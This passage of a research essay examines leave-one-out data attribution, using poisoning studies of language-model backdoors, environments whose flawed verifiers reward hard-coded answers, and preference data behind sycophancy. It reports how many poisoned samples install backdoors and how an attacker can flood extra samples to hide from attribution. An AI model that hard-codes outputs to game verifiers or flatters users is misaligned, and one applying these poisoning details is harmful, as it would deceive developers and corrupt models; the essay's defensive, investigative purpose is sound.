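Removing A doesn't move the line, because B keeps it in the same place. Removing B lowers the slope only a little, to 0.82, because A still keeps it near 1. Removing both lowers the slope to −1, which is the slope of the four ordinary points. This joint change is 11 times the sum of the two separate changes. Removing A affects the slope only after B has been removed.

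The problem gets worse as the outliers move farther away. With A at (100, 100) and B at (100, 102), the slope changes from removing each point alone nearly cancel, adding up to about 0.002 in size, while removing both still changes the slope by about 2. Huang and colleagues prove in general that as two such points move farther away together, the sum of their individual effects tends to zero, whatever their joint effect.

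A simulation by Huang and colleagues shows how redundancy masking affects a search for influential data. Ten outliers among 1,010 points changed the slope from −0.99 to 0.52. The researchers computed each point's individual effect exactly and selected the ten points with the largest effects. These ten included both outliers and ordinary points, and removing them did not restore the negative slope.

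Masking produces false negatives. Swamping is the opposite error, in which influential points make an ordinary point look influential. In the six-point data set, the ordinary point (2, −2) lies four units below the fitted line, while A lies on the line and B only two units above it. By distance, the ordinary point looks more suspicious than either outlier. Once A and B are removed, it lies on the refitted line, and removing it as well changes nothing. *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* reports a simulation in which a leave-one-out measure flagged nearly every ordinary point when swamping was strong.

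A sound environment could have a misleading score for a similar reason. Suppose it teaches the model to write lookup tables, a legitimate technique that also makes hard-coding easier. Removing the environment might then reduce hard-coding, but only because the flawed environments reward tables of expected outputs. Its positive score would be correct, even though its verifier would not need repair.

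### The case for leave-one-out

A score of zero is correct when the question is whether removing one item alone would fix the model. In the 40-environment case, removing just one of the flawed environments would not fix it. A high score would mislead a developer asking this question, who would remove the environment, retrain the model, lose some useful tasks, and still have a model that hard-codes 40% of the time.

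The but-for test also requires fewer assumptions than its rivals. Leave-one-out compares two training runs that the developer has performed. Wright's sufficient sets and Halpern and Pearl's permitted changes mostly concern runs that nobody has performed, and their verdicts can change with the choice of variables. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of causation is the right one, and aims only to show that a definition is useful. The but-for test is very useful for decisions about a single item.

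A defender of the but-for test can also argue that it works for groups. Removing six flawed environments lowers the rate by 40 points, so the six together are a but-for cause. In this example, Halpern's modified definition is equivalent to applying the but-for test to sets and keeping the smallest ones that pass. On this view, the test is sound, and the mistake is applying it to one environment at a time.

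A supporter of Wright's test can still use the but-for question. Wright's *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability* distinguishes whether someone contributed to an injury from whether the injured person would have been no worse off anyway. A court could find that both marksmen caused the death and still consider the but-for question when deciding what they owe.

Each environment's zero holds only while the other seven stay in place, so eight zeros don't mean that the eight environments together contributed nothing. After the developer removes any five, the leave-one-out score of each remaining flawed environment rises from 0 to 40 points.

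### Repair, blame and the search for an attacker

To repair the model, a developer needs a set whose joint removal ends the behavior. Fixing six of the eight verifiers is enough for now, but fixing all eight is safer because, with only six fixed, a single new flawed environment would bring the behavior back in the next training run. The degree of responsibility could show progress that the rate of hard-coding does not. After four repairs, the model still hard-codes 40% of the time, but each remaining flawed environment's degree of responsibility has risen from 1/6 to 1/2.

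Assigning blame requires a test of contribution, because leave-one-out gives the same zero score to the builder of a flawed environment and the builder of a sound one. Blame also requires more than causation. Wright's *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (2021) distinguishes causation from legal responsibility and from final liability. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent believed before acting.

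Suppose a builder delivering an environment considers three situations equally likely: its verifier is sound, it shares a flaw with two other environments, or it shares the flaw with seven. If the habit needs three flawed environments, the degrees of responsibility are 0, 1 and 1/6, and the builder's blame is their average, 7/18 or about 0.39. A builder who tested the verifier first would have had better information. Chockler and Halpern note that a court may care more about what a person should have known than what they did know.

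An attacker can reduce an item's responsibility by adding more items. If three samples are enough to install a backdoor and the attacker plants 100, each sample's responsibility is only 1/98. An investigator therefore has to check whether a sample's responsibility is above zero, however small it is. This test can still miss part of the attack. If the model trains on some planted samples only after others have fully installed the backdoor, the late ones may cause nothing, like Q when it came after P, even though they are still evidence of an attack.

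The investigator needs to know whether such samples could produce the backdoor, regardless of whether they did in this run. One test is to train a model on clean data plus the suspect samples and see whether the backdoor appears. The training set must include at least three of the planted samples, because one or two would have no detectable effect.

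## Experiments on how many poisoned samples install a behavior

The threshold of three in the 40-environment case was invented. Poisoning experiments give an idea of real thresholds because researchers plant a known number of supporting items. They vary that number, train a model at each setting, and check whether the behavior appears. None of the experiments below removed one chosen item and retrained, so any conclusions about leave-one-out scores are inferences.

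### Poisoned documents in pretraining

The largest of these experiments concerns pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of computing power. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount of text. For each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of text, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and trained with three random seeds per setting, for a total of 72 models.

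The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. They had each model continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

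In the training curves Anthropic published with the study, perplexity after the trigger stayed low in the two largest models until each had trained on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, then climbed steeply as the behavior appeared. The smallest model needed roughly 150 to 250, and the amount of clean text changed that number little.

The smallest model also had a weaker backdoor with 250 poisoned documents. Its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest models. With 500 documents, the increase was between about 355 and 460 for all four sizes. Doubling the number of poisoned documents therefore strengthened the backdoor in the smallest model but not in the two largest.

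### What a fixed count implies for leave-one-out scores

Souly and colleagues studied attacks and did not test attribution, but their runs can stand in for a removal experiment. If a training set contains 500 poisoned documents, the 250-document runs approximate removing half of them, and the 100-document runs approximate removing 80%.

| Poisoned documents kept | Share of the 500 left out | Outcome |
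| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0% | Backdoor at every size |
| 250 | 50% | Backdoor at every size, weaker at 600 million parameters |
| 100 | 80% | No backdoor at any size |

This is an approximation because the smaller sets need not be subsets of the larger ones. But if the documents are roughly interchangeable, the threshold is between 101 and 250. A set of 500 then has a slack of 250 to 399, so the developer would have to remove between 251 and 400 documents to end the behavior. Removing one leaves 499, which is still above the threshold, so every poisoned document should have a leave-one-out score of about zero.

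For the smallest model, how close the score is to zero depends on how the developer measures the behavior. If success means a perplexity increase above 50, both 250 and 500 documents succeed, and the score is exactly zero. If the developer measures perplexity directly, going from 500 documents to 250 lowers it by roughly 200 units, an average of a little less than one unit per document. A single document's contribution would still be hard to detect, since the 600-million-parameter runs with 250 documents reached perplexities from about 200 to 420.

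Because the threshold is fixed, adding clean text does not reduce the surplus of poisoned documents above it, but it does make them harder to find. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and 250 poisoned documents were enough for both. If ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the smallest model's training set would hold about 7 million documents and the largest model's about 155 million, and leave-one-out would need one retraining for each document. Training on random halves of the data would not help much either, because each half would contain about 250 of the 500 poisoned documents, which is still enough to install the backdoor.

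### Fine-tuning and the shape of the plateau

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. The number of poisoned samples largely determined attack success, even as the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the data set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

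They then searched for a simple formula that fits the results. For the Llama experiments, with n examples in total and β poisoned ones, it gives an attack success rate of

0.86 × n^(−0.86^β).

According to this formula, a success rate of 50% takes about 17 poisoned samples in a data set of 1,000 and about 20 in a data set of 100,000. The formula can also estimate a leave-one-out score, by comparing the success rate at β with the rate at β − 1. With 10,000 examples in total, it gives these values:

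| Poisoned samples | Predicted success rate | Predicted leave-one-out score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 54.8% | 3.9 points |
| 50 | 85.6% | 0.07 points |
| 100 | 86.0% | 0.00004 points |

The scores come from a fitted curve, not from retraining. Souly and colleagues warn that many formulas fit equally well and that small changes to the data can produce a different one. Still, any curve that levels off this quickly leads to the same general conclusion, that a developer could hope to measure the effect of one sample among 20 but not of one among 100.

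### What moves the threshold

The threshold also depends on how the model is trained. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned samples needed to pass 80% from 90 to 20. At the higher rate, a set of 90 samples therefore has a slack of 70, compared with none at the lower rate. A developer who tests removals in a run that uses less compute and different settings may measure a different amount of redundancy than the real model has.

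The number of poisoned samples needed also depends on how they are spread over the batches, the groups of examples behind each update. Souly and colleagues continued the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to plant the language-switching backdoor. When they put more poisoned samples in each batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suggest that a model must take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, so extra samples within the same step are partly wasted. In a related test with fully poisoned batches of 1,024 samples, the backdoor was strong after only four updates, or about 4,000 samples. They leave the hypothesis about gradient steps open for further study.

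If this is right, the threshold depends more on the number of updates that include poisoned samples than on the number of samples. Two poisoned samples in the same batch would be partly redundant, because removing one leaves an update that still pushes in the same direction. Samples placed at random in a very large pretraining corpus mostly land in different batches, but reinforcement learning puts many attempts at the same task into one batch.

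The order of the training data also matters. In the Llama experiments, poison worked best when spread evenly through fine-tuning. Poison placed at the end worked with 100 samples or more but not with 20, and the researchers have no good explanation for this. When the poison came at the beginning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the success rate to nearly zero. Clean data can therefore remove a backdoor if it comes after the poison, even though the same data has little effect when mixed in with it.

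The study's main limitation is that Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive a realistic version of the further training that developers normally do after pretraining. In a small simulation, 100 corrective examples reduced the backdoor's success rate in the poisoned GPT-3.5 model to below 30%, and similar training brought the rate in Pythia close to zero. The study also covers only simple behaviors, and the researchers don't know whether more complicated ones need more data.

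### A tool-use backdoor in 161 runs

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested a more complicated behavior, a backdoor that makes an agent issue a malicious command alongside the correct one when a trigger is present. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and considered the backdoor installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests.

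No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when poison made up nearly half of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that an attack succeeds because of how many poisoned examples the model sees, and that the fraction of the data they make up is not what matters.

The evidence against the share of poison as the deciding factor is weaker than they suggest. Sorted by share, the installation rates in their seven groups were 0%, 7%, 46%, 35%, 48%, 85% and 100%. The dip from 46% (22 of 48 runs) to 35% (6 of 17), which they cite, could easily be chance. The better argument for the count is that fewer than 750 poisoned examples never worked, whatever amount of clean data was tested. Runs with more clean data also had more training steps, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of either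 count or share.

Passing 750 did not guarantee success. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, four runs that differed only in their seed reached 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Their final training losses differed by less than 0.007, so a developer could not have used the loss to tell the weak backdoor from the strong ones.

These four results have a standard deviation of about 37 percentage points. By the calculation used earlier for seed noise, a developer would need almost 11,000 runs with an item and as many without it to place a one-point effect two standard errors from zero. Four runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, and noise this large probably occurs only near the threshold. But a real threshold is then a range of sample counts over which the chance of installation rises, and a single retraining in that range could show a large change unrelated to the removed item.

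Pallakonda and colleagues' study is closer to a removal experiment than Souly and colleagues' because it took the smaller poisoned sets from the beginning of the same shuffled list as the larger ones. A run with fewer poisoned examples therefore leaves out some of those used in a larger run. They also trained a model without any poison, and its success rate was 0%, compared with 99.6% for the fully poisoned model. The leave-group-out score of the whole poisoned set is therefore 99.6 percentage points. They did not measure the score of any single example.

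Clean examples affected how often backdoors fired without the trigger. Of the 36 installed backdoors trained with at least as much clean data as poison, 31 fired on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with 7 of the 27 trained with more poison than clean data. Removing clean data can thus turn a hidden backdoor into a behavior that appears on ordinary requests. A developer who measured only those ordinary requests would give the clean examples a negative score as a group.

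### Adding one example at a time

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found much lower thresholds. LoRA fine-tunes a model with little compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Lelle used it to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recognize malicious prompts, and planted a backdoor that makes the model call them harmless when a trigger is present. The clean data set had 546 examples.

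Ten poisoned examples had almost no effect, and 25 gave a success rate of 100%. Lelle also tested every count from 15 to 24, with three seeds at each, so this experiment comes closest among these studies to a series of leave-one-out tests.

| Poisoned examples | Mean success rate | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 31% | 9 points |
| 18 | 46% | 14 points |
| 20 | 73% | 17 points |
| 21 | 79% | 16 points |
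| 22 | 69% | 22 points |
| 23 | 92% | 2 points |
| 24 | 94% | 6 points |

Between 15 and 24 poisoned examples, each additional example raised the success rate by about seven points on average, so leave-one-out scores in this range should be well above zero. Three seeds are too few to measure these scores reliably, and the mean fell by ten points between 21 and 22 examples. With a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting a seven-point effect takes about 37 runs at each count. The seed also determined which examples Lelle poisoned, so the differences between counts measure the effect of the number of examples, not of any particular one.

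Lelle's single run with 50 examples still had a 100% success rate. Half of those examples were unnecessary, so removing any one should change nothing. The same kind of example can therefore score about seven points in a set of 20 and about zero in a set of 50.

A larger model needed fewer examples. With 15 examples, the success rate was 96% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 31% in the smaller one. If reliable success takes 23 examples in the smaller model and 15 in the larger one, a set of 25 has a slack of 2 and 10, respectively. Halving LoRA's rank, which controls the number of added weights, reduced the success rate at 25 examples from 100% to 53%. Lelle did not vary the amount of clean data, so these results don't show whether success depended on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data.

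### When half a million documents are not enough

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, report results that fit a fixed count of poisoned samples much less well. They planted documents in pretraining data to make an agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appears. The models then went through supervised fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with GRPO, all on clean data. The researchers ran the final model 32 times on each triggered prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one attempt contained the command.

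In the main experiment, about half a million poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the 100 billion training tokens. All three model sizes were trained on the same amount of text, so the differences between the models can't be due to the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data.

| Model size | Success, ordinary-text trigger | Success, rare-string trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
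| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These are averages over three seeds, and results varied widely between seeds, from 24.4% to 83.5% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary-text trigger. Changing the design of the poisoned documents, while keeping the share of poison the same, reduced the 92.7% to 3.2%. Poisoned documents are therefore interchangeable only within one design, if at all.

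Hu and colleagues also trained models with much less poison, using one seed each. With 250 documents, which was enough for the gibberish backdoor, the success rate was 0.0% in all five combinations of model size and trigger. With 2,500 it was between 0.0% and 1.4%. At 4 billion parameters with the rare-string trigger, the success rate fell from 20.0% at the full dose to 0.8% with 50,000 documents, and was 1.4% with 2,500. The 20.0% is the highest of that model's three seeds, so the decline looks steeper than it would from their average of 10.5%.

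A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 50,000 poisoned documents in a smaller corpus reached 20.8%. Models of the same size trained on about ten times as many poisoned documents averaged 4.0% across three seeds, and none exceeded 9.4%. Neither the number nor the share of poisoned documents explains this difference, since neither was higher in the more successful run. The difference may be seed noise, which Hu and colleagues consider the reason for the irregular results at their lowest doses.

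The zeros at 250 documents do not directly contradict the result from Souly and colleagues, who measured gibberish right after pretraining, whereas Hu and colleagues measured a specific action after a long period of clean training. The models may never have learned the association from 250 documents, or they may have learned it and then lost it. Results from the pretrained models can't distinguish these possibilities, because those models had not yet learned the format agents use to issue commands, and even the fully poisoned ones seldom showed the backdoor at that stage.

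The graded results suggest that a leave-one-out score can be near zero for a reason other than redundancy. Between 50,000 documents and the full 500,000, the 4-billion-parameter model's success with the rare-string trigger rose by about 19 points, or 0.00004 points per document. At that dose, each document's effect seems diluted rather than redundant, because adding documents still strengthens the backdoor. The 92.7% success with the ordinary-text trigger could be close to a plateau, but Hu and colleagues tested only one much smaller dose of that poison at this model size, 250 documents, which failed.

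### Comparing the thresholds

| Study and model | Training | Too few | Enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Souly and colleagues, 0.6 to 13 billion | Pretraining | 100 | 250 |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | Fine-tuning | – | 50 to 90 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, 4 billion | Fine-tuning | Fewer than 750 | Often, from about 1,000 |
| Lelle, 1.5 billion | Fine-tuning | 10 | 23 |
| Lelle, 7 billion | Fine-tuning | 3 | 15 |
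| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, ordinary-text trigger | Pretraining, then clean training | 250 | About 500,000 |

The number of poisoned samples that was enough to install a behavior ranges from 15 to half a million across the studies. The studies use different behaviors, triggers, models and criteria for success, so we can't tell from the table which difference matters most. They also repeat the data different numbers of times. Souly and colleagues pretrained their models on each document once, and Pallakonda and colleagues made two passes through their data. Lelle's settings give between five and six passes, so the model had roughly 130 exposures to the 23 examples.

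In most of the studies, attack success levels off once there is enough poison. That pattern carries over to new models, but a developer cannot apply this table's thresholds to them. To find out whether a particular behavior has reached the plateau, the developer has to remove data.

### From documents to environments

A training environment is a much larger unit than a document. Hu and colleagues' clean reinforcement learning stage, for example, used 200 tasks, 16 attempts per task and ten passes, or 32,000 attempts if training kept them all. A single flawed environment of that size could easily contain more than 250 examples of a bad habit, and 250 documents were enough to install the gibberish backdoor.

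The comparison is limited because a poisoned document shows the model the planted behavior directly, whereas a flawed verifier can reward the behavior only when the model produces it. With a flawed verifier, the number of useful examples therefore depends on how often the model produces the behavior.

Suppose that eight environments share a verifier flaw, that each has the size just described, and that the model hard-codes its answer in one of every 50 attempts. Suppose also that 250 rewarded attempts install the habit, a number borrowed from the pretraining study only for illustration. If all 200 tasks in an environment accept hard-coded answers, that environment supplies 200 × 16 × 10 / 50 = 640 rewarded attempts, enough to install the habit on its own. If only ten of its tasks accept them, it supplies 32.

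| Flawed tasks per environment | Rewarded attempts per environment | Environments needed | Slack among the eight | Effect of removing one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 640 | 1 | 7 | None |
| 25 | 80 | 4 | 4 | None |
| 10 | 32 | 8 | 0 | Habit disappears |

The calculation assumes a fixed rate of hard-coding. In practice, each reward makes further hard-coding more likely, so the counts are probably too low and fewer environments would be needed. But if the hypothesis about gradient steps is correct, the total number of attempts overstates an environment's influence. Hu and colleagues' 32,000 attempts correspond to only about 60 batches, because each batch contained 16 attempts at each of 32 tasks.

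None of the four studies tested whether reinforcement learning alone can install the behavior. Pallakonda and colleagues installed the backdoor by fine-tuning, then added a reinforcement learning stage that rewarded the malicious command. Attack success with and without that stage differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. This is a measured leave-one-out comparison in which the item left out is a whole training stage. The stage added almost nothing to a backdoor that already fired on at least 99.6% of triggered requests. The comparison can't show whether the stage would have installed the backdoor without the poisoned fine-tuning, because they did not train that model.

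## Experiments that remove part of the responsible data

Research on corrective unlearning is about how to repair a model corrupted by bad data when the developer has found some of that data. Removing the identified data and retraining gives one point on the removal curve, which has a plateau under redundancy and a steady slope under dilution.

### Retraining without some of the poison

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* and tested the idea on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They planted a backdoor by adding a small white patch to 500 images and giving them all the same label. In a separate experiment, they swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, about 5,000 images. They then removed a random share of the altered images, from 10% to 100% in 10-point steps, and retrained from scratch each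 time.

The confusion between cats and dogs shrank steadily as the researchers removed a larger share of the responsible data. The backdoor did not weaken until they had removed about 80% of the poisoned images, so 150 of the 500 were enough to sustain it. They saw similar trends when they poisoned only 0.2% of the data, or 100 images.

The backdoor follows the curve that redundancy predicts, while the label confusion looks more like dilution. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, suggest why the two differ. Swapped labels have no common feature, so the model must memorize each one, and removing a mislabeled cat image undoes what the model learned from it. With a backdoor, the model learns the same link between the patch and a class from every backdoored image, so it still learns that link from the images that remain.

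Schoepf and colleagues repeated the backdoor experiment with 100, 500 and 1,000 poisoned images. They measured a model's accuracy on test images that carry the trigger, as a percentage of the accuracy of a model retrained without any poison, and called this the share of poison "healed". An untouched poisoned model already scores above zero, partly because some triggered images belong to the class that the attacker chose.

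| Treatment | Healed, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Healed, Imagenette |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.24% | 12.64% |
| Retraining without one poisoned image | 19.49% | 12.74% |
| Retraining without 10% to 100% of the poison (average) | 40.68% | 25.82% |
| Schoepf and colleagues' method, same shares (average) | 93.72% | 97.28% |
| Retraining without any poison | 100% | 100% |

Retraining without one poisoned image is an actual leave-one-out test. It changed the score by 1.25 points on the CIFAR images and by 0.1 points on Imagenette, another image set, with a different type of network. Both changes are well within the variation between scenarios. Removing all the poison changed the score by more than 80 points. Schoepf and colleagues did not test every poisoned image in turn, but their results are direct evidence of redundancy masking, which the poisoning studies on language models could only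 suggest.

The average of 40.68% obscures a threshold. If retraining healed nothing beyond the initial 18.24% at the seven lowest shares of identified poison, and healed everything at 80%, 90% and 100%, the average would be 42.8%, close to the reported figure.

Schoepf and colleagues' own method shrinks the weights that matter much more for the identified poison than for the training data as a whole. It does not retrain the model, so the undiscovered images cannot reintroduce the backdoor. On the CIFAR images, this lowered ordinary accuracy by an average of 1.41 percentage points. The method depends on a trigger that the poisoned images share. Goel and colleagues had already found that its predecessor removed the backdoor but was ineffective against the swapped labels.

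A developer may not know of any poisoned training images. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from one misclassified test image and traces the training images responsible. In its experiments, retraining from scratch worked surprisingly well even when the removed set included clean images by mistake. A developer who doesn't know the slack can therefore remove more images than seem necessary.

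### Removing bad advice from a language model

Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, ran a comparable test on a language model. They fine-tuned it on 6,000 samples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on bad advice about one subject can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In this model, 18.72% of test answers were misaligned. Rosser and Lee then tried several ways of choosing 6,000 documents to remove, and retrained the model.

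| How they chose the documents to remove | Bad documents left | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No removal | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| At random | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| Influence functions | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Similarity of internal activity | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Classifier on internal activity | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Language model as judge | 163 | 0.00% |
| Known source | 0 | 0.00% |

Removing a random half of the bad documents reduced misalignment by a quarter. Using the classifier to remove three quarters of them reduced it by 86%. The first removals therefore seem to matter less than later ones, which suggests some redundancy, though there was no plateau like the one for the image backdoor.

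Part of the difference may come from the proportion of bad advice in the remaining data. Random removal took out ordinary conversations at the same rate, so bad advice still made up half of the data, whereas the classifier cut its share to a quarter. The number of bad documents left also predicts misalignment imperfectly. Influence functions left fewer of them than the similarity method but twice as much misalignment, so either some documents cause more misalignment than others or results vary by several points between training runs.

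### Mislabeled pairs in real preference data

The researchers in these experiments knew which data were bad, but with real training data they would have to identify them. Two studies have tried to do this for preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method of preference training, makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one.

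In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied OLMo 2, an open model whose training data is public. After preference training, the 7-billion-parameter version sometimes complies with a harmful request if the user adds a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. It did so in 7.63% of responses to such prompts, but almost never before preference training.

To find the source of the harmful behavior, Xiao and Aranguri compared the model's activations (the internal values it computes while reading text) for harmful and harmless responses. The average difference gave them a direction associated with the behavior. They then computed the difference in activations between the chosen and rejected responses in each of the 378,341 training pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched that direction.

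Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs and retraining lowered the rate by 63%, to 2.86%, while removing 30,000 random pairs left it at 6.67%. Many of the top-ranked pairs were plainly mislabeled, with the chosen response complying with a harmful request and the rejected one refusing. Swapping the labels of the top-ranked pairs instead of deleting them cut the rate by 78%, although the model also became somewhat worse at mathematics.

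Much of this behavior came from a small part of the data. A language model ranked the pairs by how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one, and removing the top 3,000, less than 1% of the data, lowered the rate to 3.48%. Three removals of random pairs gave rates between 6.67% and 8.18%, so retraining alone does not explain the drop. If the cause had been redundant, the first removals would have had little effect. Removing ten times as many pairs by the same ranking did not lower the rate further, so the remaining 3% or so must have a source that the ranking did not find.

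Removing all the data from certain language models worked best. Twenty models had written the responses, and a few of them were overrepresented among the top-ranked pairs. When Xiao and Aranguri removed all the data from four of these models, the rate fell by as much as 85%, depending on how they had ranked the pairs.

### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

The same method failed on a different behavior in OLMo 3, the next model in the series. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies sycophantic agreement, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. The model answers a multiple-choice question, and the user replies with a challenge such as "Are you sure?". The rate of sycophantic agreement is how often the model then switches to a wrong answer, averaged over 11 challenges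 and 1,000 questions that every model in the study first answers correctly.

Preference training raised the rate in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 from 12% to 32%. The data consist of about 260,000 pairs from three sources:

- In 125,000 strong–weak pairs, the large model Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one.
- In 125,000 judged pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse responses from a pool of 23 models.
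- The other 10,000 pairs are conversations with several turns.

Blank and colleagues found no overt examples of the behavior. Users could object to an earlier answer only in conversations with several turns, and 11 of those involved a factual correction. None of the 11 showed sycophantic agreement. The researchers also had a language model rate how far each response in the data endorsed the user's position. Chosen responses agreed with the user slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time.

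They then ranked the pairs with Xiao and Aranguri's method and removed up to 60,000 of them, but the model remained about as sycophantic. A second method scored each strong–weak pair by how strongly it favored responses that an instruction to yield to social pressure would make more likely. Under OLMo 3's own training settings, training on the 25,000 top-scoring pairs produced no more sycophancy than training on 25,000 random ones. Removing the top-scoring pairs did not reduce sycophancy either.

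Swapping the labels did change the behavior. Training on the strong–weak pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 38%. When Blank and colleagues made the small model's responses the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%, below the 12% measured before preference training. Both runs used the same prompts and responses, so the difference came from which model's responses were chosen and which were rejected. The large Qwen model is itself about 22 times as sycophantic as the small one in the same test.

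The swap also reduced the model's accuracy on the full set of multiple-choice questions from 58% to 39%, partly because the model often gave no usable answer. Learning from a weaker model may therefore have made it too limited to be sycophantic. Two OLMo 2 models provide a better comparison because the smaller one is more sycophantic (46% against 27%). Choosing the smaller model's responses produced a student with a sycophancy rate of 18%, and choosing the larger model's produced one with a rate of 12%, with little difference in accuracy. Across 15 such pairings, the ratio of the two teachers' rates explained about three quarters of the variation between students.

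The contrast between better and worse responses matters as well as the chosen text. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses raised the rate to only 21%, while six other training methods that use this contrast raised it at least as much as DPO did.

### Redundancy or dilution

Blank and colleagues found that about 75,000 strong–weak pairs are enough to match the released model's sycophancy after preference training. They conclude that a developer could remove more than 70% of the data without reducing sycophancy. However, their runs on random subsets of the strong–weak pairs suggest that the data is less redundant than this conclusion implies.

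| Strong–weak pairs used | Sycophancy rate | Points gained per 1,000 added pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.5% | – |
| 10,000 | 14.3% | 0.18 |
| 20,000 | 17.9% | 0.36 |
| 50,000 | 27.3% | 0.31 |
| 75,000 | 31.1% | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 33.0% | 0.08 |
| 125,000 | 38.1% | 0.20 |

The last 25,000 pairs, a fifth of the total, account for a fifth of the rise (5.1 of 25.6 points), as dilution predicts. The gains slowed between 50,000 and 100,000 pairs, so there is some saturation. The error margins cover only the choice of questions, not differences between training runs. If the final run happened to come out high, the curve is closer to a plateau than it looks. Blank and colleagues call the signal diffuse and describe the growth as a power law that resembles how the model learns the preferences in general.

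The 70% figure depends on which pairs the developer removes. The 75,000 pairs that suffice all come from the more potent half of the data. Removing 70% of the full data at random would leave only about 37,000 strong–weak pairs and as many judged ones, and Blank and colleagues did not test that mixture.

The judged pairs also complicate the comparison with the released model. Training on them alone raised the sycophancy rate from 12.5% to 21.1%. But training on the strong–weak pairs alone gave 38.1%, compared with 31.6% for the full data, so adding the other pairs reduced sycophancy. If the 10,000 multi-turn conversations made little difference, the judged half has a leave-group-out score of about −6.5 points, which would make the judged pairs look like a way to reduce sycophancy.

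This may explain why removing 60,000 pairs had so little effect. If each pair contributed equally, losing 23% of the data should have lowered the rate by about four points. But a filter that removed pairs from both halves would have removed some that increase sycophancy and some that reduce it, and the two effects could have canceled out even if the data had no redundancy.

On balance, dilution explains most of this case. The strong–weak pairs seem to be nearly interchangeable, and each still adds a little when more than 100,000 others are present. At the end of the curve, one pair adds about 0.0002 percentage points. Even with seed noise of only one point, estimating that effect at two standard errors from zero would take roughly 200 million runs with the pair and as many without it, so leave-one-out attribution is useless here.

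Leave-one-out attribution works much better on a larger unit. Pairing a very sycophantic model with a much less sycophantic one is a single choice by the developer, and reversing it changes the rate by more than 37 points. Training environments may have an equivalent unit, such as a verifier template that many of them share. A developer could repair the template and retrain instead of testing the environments one by one.

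### Which stage of training produces sycophancy

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) concludes that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning establish most of a model's sycophancy, which seems to contradict Blank and colleagues. Yang and colleagues tested three open model families, including OLMo 3, after each stage of training. On average, the models were about as sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning as at the end of training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four.

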